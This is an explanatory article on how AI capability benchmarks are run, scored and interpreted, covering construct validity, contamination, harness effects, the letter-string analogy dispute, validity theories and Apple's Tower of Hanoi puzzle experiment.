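# What AI Capability Tests Show: Disputes over the Meaning of Benchmark Results

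## What a capability test is and how its score is read

A capability test is a set of tasks that researchers give to an artificial intelligence (AI) model to find out what it can do. The usual form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies and governments use them when deciding what to deploy and regulate.

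*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the reference answer. Most arguments about results are over what the score shows about the phenomenon, and people rarely dispute the score itself. Two researchers can agree that a model answered 90% of the questions correctly and still disagree about whether it can reason, because "it can reason" is a claim about far more than those questions.

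### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. The result is a base model, which they refine in post-training, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer, so the reward can be automatic.

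A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The same report includes an example with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube" and then fitted an explanation to each line. A reasoning model wrote out several candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Whether a chain of thought records how the model actually reached its answer is disputed.

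### Running the test and scoring it

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* illustrates the procedure with GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The evaluator puts each question and its four options into a template with instructions for replying, then sends it to the model. A small program searches the reply for a letter and compares it with the answer key. Four popular code libraries implement even this simple procedure with four different templates. When Epoch AI varied the template and the randomness setting for one open model, the average score moved between 74% and 80%. Scores varied about as much when runs were repeated with nothing changed. Variation of this size is expected with so few questions, because the standard error near a score of 77% is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about three percentage points.

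Many newer tests give the model a job, such as repairing a fault in a program, instead of a question. The model acts as an agent, taking a step, seeing what happened and then taking another. It works through a harness (some researchers say scaffold), the software that controls its tools, its memory and what it sees at each step. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fault reports from real software projects, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness changed the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports a larger effect on a materials-science benchmark, where OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% with tools and 38% without them.

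Even with the harness fixed, the same model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two ways to score repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts and gets three tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, about 42%. A headline score is nearly useless if readers can't tell which of these it is.

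### What a score is supposed to measure

A construct is the capacity that a test is meant to measure but that no one can observe directly. Reasoning, for example, is a construct, unlike the number of correct answers, which can be counted. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can check with a tape measure.

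Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of what the test is meant to measure. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives the example of LinkedIn's puzzle games, which rank players against groups such as chief executives by how fast they finish. Speed at sudoku is easy to measure accurately, but it is a poor measure of intelligence.

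Psychologists and linguists also distinguish performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, its general ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with a student who passes by cheating without knowing the subject and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. For AI models, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions, a definition that doesn't refer to what a model "knows". They add that researchers are much quicker to doubt that a good score shows competence than that a bad score shows a lack of it.

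A test-taker can score well without the ability a test was built to measure by using a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test items without using that ability. If the longest option is correct in every question of a multiple-choice history test, someone who always picks the longest option will get full marks without knowing any history. Shortcuts tend to fail when conditions change. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of Maha, who finds her way by a rule about right turns. The rule stops working if one of the turns is blocked or if she is in another city.

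Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A model pre-trained on a web page containing a quiz and its answer key may reproduce the key, like a student who saw the exam in advance. This can happen by accident, since the training text comes from across the internet and benchmarks are often public.

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. For example, a spelling test is saturated if the five best models all get 98% or 99%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index based on the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores, divided by the estimated error of that gap. The paper labels saturation "high" once the gap is smaller than about 0.6 of the error, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks examined reached that level. Because the index measures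 how close the top models' scores are to each other, it can also be high when those models all have middling scores. Close scores near full marks may be good news if the test was valid and the models have mastered the task.

### One arithmetic test, two wrong readings

Suppose a researcher writes 100 multiplication problems, each with two three-digit numbers, and posts them online with the answers. She wants to know which of two models can multiply.

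The first model's training data included her web page, and the model scores 92% by reproducing answers from it. When she writes 100 new problems of the same kind, it gets 5 right.

The second model solves each problem by long multiplication, which takes about 120 tokens. To save money, she has capped every reply at 50 tokens, so nearly all the model's replies stop before reaching an answer, and it scores 3%. With the cap at 500 tokens, it scores 96% on the old problems and does as well on the new ones.

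Going by the original scores, she would have picked the wrong model, which led by 89 points. She found this out only by changing the problems in one case and the cap in the other, and seeing how the score changed. Millière and Rathkopf would say that the first model has performance without competence, because a giant lookup table of memorised sums cannot be extended to new ones.

Both errors occur in practice. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately produced the first. They trained small language models on text that included copies of MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. With around 100 copies, scores jumped. When the researchers changed either the numbers or the wording of the problems and kept the other the same, scores fell to nearly zero, about the same as for models that had never seen the test. The experiment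 shows how training on test problems can inflate a score, but the models were tiny by current standards (at most 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it doesn't show how much of a large model's score comes from this effect.

There is more direct evidence for one recent large model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers let public base models keep writing after they had answered a test question. The Baidu model wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, though none of these were in its input. On a programming benchmark it reproduced a typing error from the original. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test items this way. Its GSM8K score was 91.21, which drops to 17.21 if every such item is marked wrong. The lower score doesn't estimate the model's real ability, since it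 might have solved some of those problems unaided, but the higher score is no longer good evidence that it can solve them.

Scores that are too low get less attention. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several faults in the grading, which had, for example, rejected "96.12" because the key had "96.124991…". With the faults corrected and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar bug in a widely used testing library, which scored the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions at about 70%. Output limits can also lower scores. Epoch AI had to drop several hosting services from a comparison because one open model needed more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA-Diamond, and the services allowed fewer.

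### Why the disputes have multiplied

In their essay, Bean and colleagues contrast the benchmarks of a decade ago, which measured things like accuracy in recognising handwritten digits, with current ones for "reasoning" or "harmlessness". The task in a digit test is almost identical to the capacity being measured, but the tasks in a reasoning test are much further from reasoning itself, and people disagree about how the two are related. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where the organisers asked researchers to walk to different parts of the room according to how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. The researchers scattered, with almost no consensus on how to define AI reasoning or on whether it exists at all.

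A broad word also allows more than one explanation of the same score. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) states that a failure counts against a model having a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", for example, but a model may receive that word as three tokens rather than as separate letters, in which case the error reflects the model's input more than its reasoning.

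The cause of a fall in score can be hard to diagnose. Millière and Rathkopf recount an exchange about analogies between strings of letters, in which a model is shown how one string changes and must change another in the same way. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person on these problems. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the order of the alphabet, saw the models' scores fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb's team replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the model to count positions, which language models do badly without a tool, so the drop might reflect trouble with counting rather than with analogy. Both sides accepted the drop, which fits either explanation, and only a further experiment that gave the models help with counting could begin to show which is right.

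Outsiders mostly cannot look inside the strongest models to settle such questions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, these models' inner workings are trade secrets, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers also do not track or disclose contamination. Outside researchers therefore do much of their detailed work on smaller, open models, and a weakness they find there may not exist in the strongest ones.

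The July 2026 Quanta essay traces the resulting series of opposing findings. In mid-2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on certain puzzles. Shortly afterwards, such models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A Santa Fe Institute study then found models using shortcuts to solve visual puzzles. After that, AI-assisted work by Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao matched or improved on known solutions to 67 mathematical problems, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem. These results come from different models and tasks, so they do not strictly contradict each other. The conflict arises when people treat each one as a verdict on "AI reasoning".

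### Three questions to ask of a result

Much of the confusion clears if one takes the following questions separately, since a result can pass one and fail the next.

1. **Was the test sound?** The tasks must be solvable, the grading must accept right answers, and the harness and output limits must leave the model room to work. The researcher's 50-token cap fails here, and so does the original grading of CORE-Bench.

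2. **Does success or failure on it show the capacity in question?** A test can run without a fault and still reward a shortcut, or penalise a model for something other than the capacity, as the shuffled alphabet may have done. Answering this takes evidence from outside the score, such as results on altered items.

3. **Does the finding still hold for later models?** A result may be correct about the models in the study and out of date within months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, listed mathematical problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not solve. OpenAI's model solved its open problem the following May.

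## Defining the capacity a test is meant to measure

The letter-string analogies that Webb's team and Lewis and Mitchell disagreed about look like this: if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people say ijl, because they read the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The rule "replace the last letter with d" fits the example just as well and gives ijd, but researchers who use these puzzles count only ijl as correct.

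Now suppose the 26 letters come in a shuffled order that begins x y l k w b and later runs t n j r q. The same puzzle becomes "If xyl changes to xyk, what does tnj change to?" In this alphabet k comes right after l, so the last letter has again moved forward by one. The letter after j is r, so the answer is tnr. Nobody has learned this order by heart, so a solver has to apply the idea of "next letter" to it.

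The argument over such puzzles from 2023 to 2025 was mainly about whether they measure analogical reasoning, so it is a useful introduction to the problem of defining a construct.

### The letter-string dispute

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles as a small-scale way to study how people make analogies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote a new set and gave it to 57 students and to OpenAI's GPT-3. The set used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, deleting a repeated letter or correcting a wrong letter. In harder items, the second string also looked different from the first, for instance with every letter doubled or with "cold cool warm" in place of letters. GPT-3 beat the students overall, mainly because it did better on the simpler items. It tended to struggle with the same types of item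 as the students (a correlation of 0.7). Webb and colleagues concluded that the model could solve a broad range of analogy problems without any training on them.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, doubted this, partly because web pages discuss such puzzles and GPT-3 might have learned from them. They shuffled the alphabet into the order used above and widened the step from one letter to two, so that xyl becomes xyw and tnj becomes tnq. A group of 121 students did about as well on these items as on the originals. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. It stayed higher on the other two, sorting and deleting a repeated letter, where the question already contains every letter of the answer.

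*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on what it calls counterfactual tasks, which change the usual conditions of a task, such as coding or deduction, but keep the general procedure for solving it the same. A model that has learned the general procedure should do about as well under the changed conditions, while a model whose procedure works only under the usual conditions should score lower. The paper found that the models mostly stayed above chance under the changed conditions but relied at least partly on procedures that didn't transfer.

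Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with 28 shuffled alphabets, several alphabets made of symbols, and 263 human participants. On plain items, across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People's accuracy barely changed across alphabets, while the models' accuracy dropped. The contrast was weaker on harder items, where people did badly too. With one added complication, people scored 36% and GPT-4 27%.

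In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) tested their explanation that the models had trouble with counting letter positions and not with the analogy itself. They gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code, which it used mainly to look up letter positions, and its accuracy rose to roughly the human level. GPT-4 did equally well with a second, newly made alphabet, so it was probably not recalling published answers.

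Lewis and Mitchell disagreed, arguing that a solver working with a shuffled alphabet needs to know only which letter comes next, not that b is the sixth letter. When they asked GPT-4 directly for the letter before or after a given one in such an alphabet, it was right at least 97% of the time.

Both sides' evidence has flaws. Webb's team told the version of GPT-4 without the tool to give only its answer, whereas the version with the tool usually wrote out its working. Some of the improvement may therefore come from working step by step. The counting explanation does get some support from the items that extended a sequence by a step of two. GPT-4 with the tool got nine out of ten of these wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to find the size of the step.

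Counting can't explain all of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They also tested digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers with one cell left blank. With the blank in its usual bottom-right position, GPT-4 scored 81% and people scored 72%. With the blank elsewhere, GPT-4 scored 48% and people scored 77%. Moving the blank adds no counting, and in a separate check GPT-4 always identified the blank's position correctly. Counting probably explains part of the models' trouble with shuffled alphabets, but they also depended on familiar formats in a way that people did not.

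### What later models do with the same puzzles

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five models newer than GPT-3 and GPT-4 on 1,200 items each from Webb's shuffled-alphabet benchmark. They do not mention giving the models a code tool.

| Model | Step of one letter | Step of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
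| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People averaged 51.5% on the two-letter items in Webb's earlier study. Four of the five models scored higher, so the old finding that language models fail on shuffled alphabets no longer holds in general, though not all current models succeed. Long and colleagues add that their results come from a single alphabet and don't establish general reasoning ability. The shuffled alphabet may also have been in the models' training data, since Hodel and West published it in 2023.

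Low scores also need careful interpretation, because a model can give a wrong answer by following an unintended rule. Repairing a sequence was the weakest task at a step of two for three of the models that Long and colleagues tested, with Kimi-K3 at 48%, GLM-5.3 at 7% and Qwen3.8-27B at 3%. In Webb's 2024 experiment, GPT-4 with code got all ten such items wrong, but every answer followed another rule that fitted the example. Lewis and Mitchell illustrate how this can happen with a puzzle in which bfghi becomes efghi. The intended rule is to repair the alphabetical order, so hirkl should become hijkl, but a solver who reads the change as "replace the first letter with e" will answer eirkl. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer and did not sort the errors by type, so some of their models may have found a rule that the scorers did not intend. ConceptARC, a set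 of visual puzzles, raises the reverse problem of right answers that come from unintended rules.

### Four kinds of evidence about a test of reasoning

Psychologists who write tests for people have standard names for most of the complaints in this dispute.

Content validity is how much of a construct a test covers. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, takes his account of reasoning from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used theory of human mental abilities. In that theory, reasoning is a broad ability used in narrower tasks, including continuing a sequence, drawing a conclusion from premises, and planning several steps ahead. Letter-string problems mostly resemble the sequence task, so even a perfect score leaves deduction and planning untested. The scoring rule also needs justification. Webb's team relied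 on intuition to decide which answers showed abstract reasoning, and Lewis and Mitchell adopted the same rule to compare results.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a score correlates with some outcome outside the test. Freiesleben imagines someone choosing a model to fill in tax forms because it scored well on reasoning. To defend that choice, they would have to show that models with higher reasoning scores make fewer mistakes on tax forms. It's hard to name an equivalent outcome for letter-string tasks, since nobody does them as a job.

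A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with other measures as expected. For example, two good tests of reasoning should rank models in roughly the same order. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory also predicts that strong reasoners tend to have good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which doesn't fit that prediction.

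A test has discriminant validity if its scores do not track abilities that the construct excludes. Freiesleben gives the example of emotional intelligence, which should be largely independent of reasoning. Webb's objection about counting concerns this kind of validity, because a score that depends heavily on counting partly measures counting ability. Discriminant validity is hard to establish for language models because a newer model is often better at many things at once, so its scores on unrelated tests rise together. Researchers have tried to separate the abilities by fitting statistical models to many scores.

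### What the makers of benchmarks report

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark makers deal with such questions. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine experts then examined those and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For every article, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored them and what the article claimed.

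About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 48% of these definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has several competing definitions or no clear one. Together, these figures imply that only about four in ten articles gave a widely agreed definition.

About 43% of the benchmarks took items from earlier benchmarks, and 38% took them from human exams or other existing sources. Elsewhere the paper gives 38% for both kinds of reuse combined, so these two figures are less certain than the others. Reused items keep choices made for another purpose. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle large numbers.

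Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. In the rest, readers had little way of telling a real lead from noise. Fifty-three percent of all the articles gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did.

These percentages depend on judgement. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and anything after 2024.

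Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Its creators attributed the problems' difficulty to a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean's team would like to see how much each contributes. The creators had also noticed that an arithmetic error could ruin an otherwise sound solution, so they gave their model a calculator, much as Webb's team later gave GPT-4 a code tool. Bean's team judges GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics but is less comfortable with treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

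### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Freiesleben compares three accounts from psychology of what developers would have to show before they could say that a benchmark measures reasoning. Freiesleben defends the oldest, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of predicted relations, which they called a nomological network. A network for reasoning might predict that people who reason well also have good working memories, that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence, and that it shows up in sequence puzzles, syllogisms and planning problems. Freiesleben wants researchers to write down such a network before writing any test items. They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a weighted reasoning score, and compute that score for many models.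 If the correlations match the network's predictions, the benchmark measures reasoning as that network defines it.

When the correlations don't match what the network predicts, either the benchmark or the network could be at fault, and the data alone aren't enough to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because machine-learning benchmark design is still immature.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues set a stricter standard in 2004. They held that a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for language models. Researchers who study how models work internally have found mechanisms for narrow operations such as addition, but nothing that clearly corresponds to reasoning in general.

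*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) provides an example of causal evidence. It reports experiments on small open models with two of the letter-string rules, moving the last letter forward and moving the first letter back. The researchers paired prompts that began with the same letters but followed different rules. They copied internal activity from the model's run on one prompt into its run on the other, and measured how far this pushed the model towards a different answer. Such an experiment can show that some part of a model carries the rule, which a correlation between benchmarks cannot show. But evidence about two rules in small models is still far from evidence of "analogical reasoning".

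Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who worked on educational testing, gave a third answer. They treated validity as a property of a particular interpretation of a score, so the same score can be valid evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and assumptions A together imply an inference I. Three assumptions are enough to infer that a model will do about as well on new items of the same kind: the model wasn't fitted to the test items, the items are independent draws from a single source, and there are plenty of them. Stronger inferences need further assumptions. Researchers have to state these, look for evidence on each one, and narrow the inference if the evidence doesn't support it.

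If GPT-3 hadn't seen Webb's original items in training, its score on them supported a prediction about new items in the ordinary alphabet. Extending that prediction to other alphabets required assuming that letter order makes no difference. Hodel and West tested this assumption and found it false for GPT-3.

Freiesleben (2026) objects that Messick and Kane's approach gives researchers little help in deciding what reasoning is. He doesn't reject the approach, and he and Zezulka use it for benchmarks such as ImageNet, where the task is to classify photographs. His case for starting with a network is convincing for a word as contested as "reasoning", because two researchers with different networks can at least see where they differ.

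The weak point is that Freiesleben takes the network from human psychology, so that "reasoning" will keep its ordinary meaning. If a model's abilities fit together differently from a person's, even flawless benchmarks will produce correlations that don't match the network. Researchers who suspect the benchmarks first could then spend a long time repairing sound tests. Freiesleben accepts that the network may need revising for language models, but he has no simple rule for deciding when. Correlations would also have done little to settle the letter-string dispute, which was about what caused particular errors. Giving the model a tool or moving a blank cell tests the cause of an error more directly.

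### Starting from the claim

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to make some use of a benchmark before anyone has settled what reasoning is. They begin with the claim that someone wants to make. Some claims concern a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the problems in a particular textbook. Others concern a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask how far the claim goes beyond what the test measured, and whether the argument has to rely on a construct. The further the claim goes, the more evidence it needs.

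Their main example is a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Someone might claim that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, or that it has reached the level of human experts in mathematical reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues find the first claim reasonable because the two kinds of problem require overlapping techniques. Even this claim needs checking, since Olympiad problems are meant to be solvable with school mathematics. The claim about expert reasoning is much less secure. To assess it, they would want to know whether the problems cover all aspects of reasoning, whether the scores agree with other tests of reasoning, and whether the system does as well on problems in other formats.

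The claims about the letter-string results can be sorted in the same way. The first two are about a criterion. Webb's data support the claim that GPT-3 did at least as well as a group of students on plain items in the ordinary alphabet, but the claim that it can solve such items in any alphabet is false. The third claim, that GPT-3 has a general capacity for analogical reasoning, is about a construct, and supporting or rejecting it required far more evidence than either side had. Much of the argument came from treating evidence about the second claim as if it settled the third.

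This approach keeps people from discarding a benchmark just because it falls short of measuring reasoning. But they will still disagree about the largest claims, because someone who thinks reasoning includes common sense will want different evidence from someone who doesn't. They need something like Freiesleben's network to address that disagreement.

### Giving human tests to models

Many benchmarks take their items from tests for people. In *Position* (2025), Tom Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to read a model's result on such a test as a measure of a human-like trait. Psychologists calibrate a human test on a particular population, and its scores have an established meaning only for that population. Sühr and colleagues ask researchers to develop tests specifically for AI.

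In 2022, Webb's team noted that people who are good at one kind of analogy problem tend to be good at others, and took GPT-3's success on digit matrices as evidence that it had acquired the core capabilities behind analogy. That inference assumes that abilities found together in people are also found together in a language model. In their 2024 reply, the team explained why a model might be poor at counting but good at analogy, writing that there is no particular reason to expect mental processes to vary together in artificial systems as they do in people. The point is reasonable, but it also weakens their earlier inference from digit matrices to analogy in general.

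Hodel and West also argue that scoring above or below a group of students on these puzzles doesn't show whether a model can reason. Adults would probably outscore children, but that wouldn't mean children can't reason about new problems. Hodel and West instead used their human results to confirm that the altered items were still solvable.

Developers can also prepare a program for a human test in ways that aren't open to a person taking it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, points out that a programmer who knows the types of question on an intelligence test can work out the solutions and write them into a program. The program's score then reflects the programmer's intelligence more than its own. The ANALOGY program was built in roughly this way in the 1960s.

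These are good reasons not to report an IQ for a model, but weaker reasons to abandon human tests altogether. Freiesleben thinks established tests can guide the design of new ones, provided researchers recheck the conditions that depend on who is taking the test, such as whether the test-taker has already seen the answers. Lewis and Mitchell did roughly this when they altered the human puzzles and gave the same new items to people and models. Tests made purely for AI would have their own problem, because if one measured a trait that only AI models have, its makers could hardly call that trait "reasoning" without misleading most readers.

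### Abilities that a human standard can hide

A test designed around people can also make a model look worse than it is. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains this using research on infants and animals. In experiments, babies stare longer at objects that seem to float without support than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. They have some grasp of gravity, but poor control of their hands may hide it when they drop their toys.

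Firestone also gives an example that points the other way, a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but this could be because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised Nim among people and taught him sign language, which removed that obstacle. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack a human capacity for language. Removing an obstacle can therefore produce evidence that an ability is missing, as well as evidence that it exists.

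Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons between machines and people. Researchers can place human-like limits on the machine, place machine-like limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. His examples come mostly from image recognition.

Millière and Rathkopf extend the argument to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something incidental to that ability may have caused it. One such factor is an extra demand in the task. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English tests whether it can make an explicit judgement about grammar. Researchers can instead check which sentence the model gives the higher probability, and by this measure models are often more sensitive to grammar than their explicit answers suggest. Another possible factor is too little computation before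 the answer. When Long and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the one-letter items rose from 89% to 99%.

Unequal preparation can distort a comparison too. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

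Millière and Rathkopf also criticize what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model can't really have an ability if it solves a problem differently from a person. They judge a method by whether it works on new cases, so if a model adds numbers correctly by a general method that no human uses, they would still say that it can add. They want researchers to start with human abilities as a guide to what to look for, since those are the only clear examples available, and to revise what they look for as they learn how models work.

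Critics can also overestimate the people they compare machines with. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. In the letter-string tests, people averaged only about 50% on Webb's two-letter items and 26% on the most complicated items in Lewis and Mitchell's study. If a sharp drop in scores on harder versions shows that a system lacks general reasoning, then many of the human participants lacked it too.

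A defender of a model could blame every failure on some incidental factor. To prevent this, Millière and Rathkopf require that the factor both lower the score and be independent of the ability in question. Researchers can test the first condition by removing the factor and running the test again. Independence is harder to establish, and the letter-string dispute stalled over it. Webb's team regard counting as separate from analogy. Lewis and Mitchell think that a solver who really understood "the next letter" would not need to count, so they take the model's reliance on counting as a sign that something is missing. Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking inside the model to see whether the same parts produce its failures and its successes. Outside researchers could do that with a small open model, but not with GPT-4.

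## Apple's puzzle experiment and the replies to it

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple started a much larger argument about what a model's failure shows. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four classic puzzles and made the puzzles steadily bigger. Accuracy fell to almost zero at sizes that looked modest, and the team concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems. Critics pointed to causes other than poor reasoning, much as Webb's team had done for letter strings.

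### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The team distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because of contamination. Human contestants did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 problems were no harder, yet the models did worse on them. The 2024 problems may have been in the models' training data. With a puzzle, researchers can control the size of the problem by adding pieces without changing the rules.

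| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves at size N |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to N |
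| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order | Roughly proportional to N |

Most of the experiments compared a model that writes a chain of thought with a version that doesn't. The pairs were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 and the standard model DeepSeek-V3. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller relative of R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools. A program then played through the moves in each answer. An answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the moves solved the puzzle, though the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

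On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of language models, reads Apple's charts as showing that Claude with thinking was right less than 80% of the time on seven disks and almost never on eight. His essay, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, did a lot to spread the result.

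As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Close to the size where accuracy collapsed, they began to write shorter ones, although they were mostly far below the token limit. The effect was largest in o3-mini. Apple's team took the decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models use extra computation.

Shojaee and colleagues also tried adding a solution algorithm to the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This surprised them because working out a solution should take much more computation than following one.

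### How small errors add up

The standard way to move N disks is to move the top N − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and move the N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves. Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023, and one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong.

If a model gets each move right with probability p, regardless of earlier moves, its chance of completing all 2^N − 1 moves without an error is p^(2^N − 1).

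| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | under 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 0% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% |

A solver that is equally reliable on each move can thus go from mostly right to almost always wrong when a few disks are added. Any solver that makes occasional slips, including a careful person with a pencil, should show this collapse in accuracy, so the collapse alone is weak evidence about whether the solver understands the puzzle.

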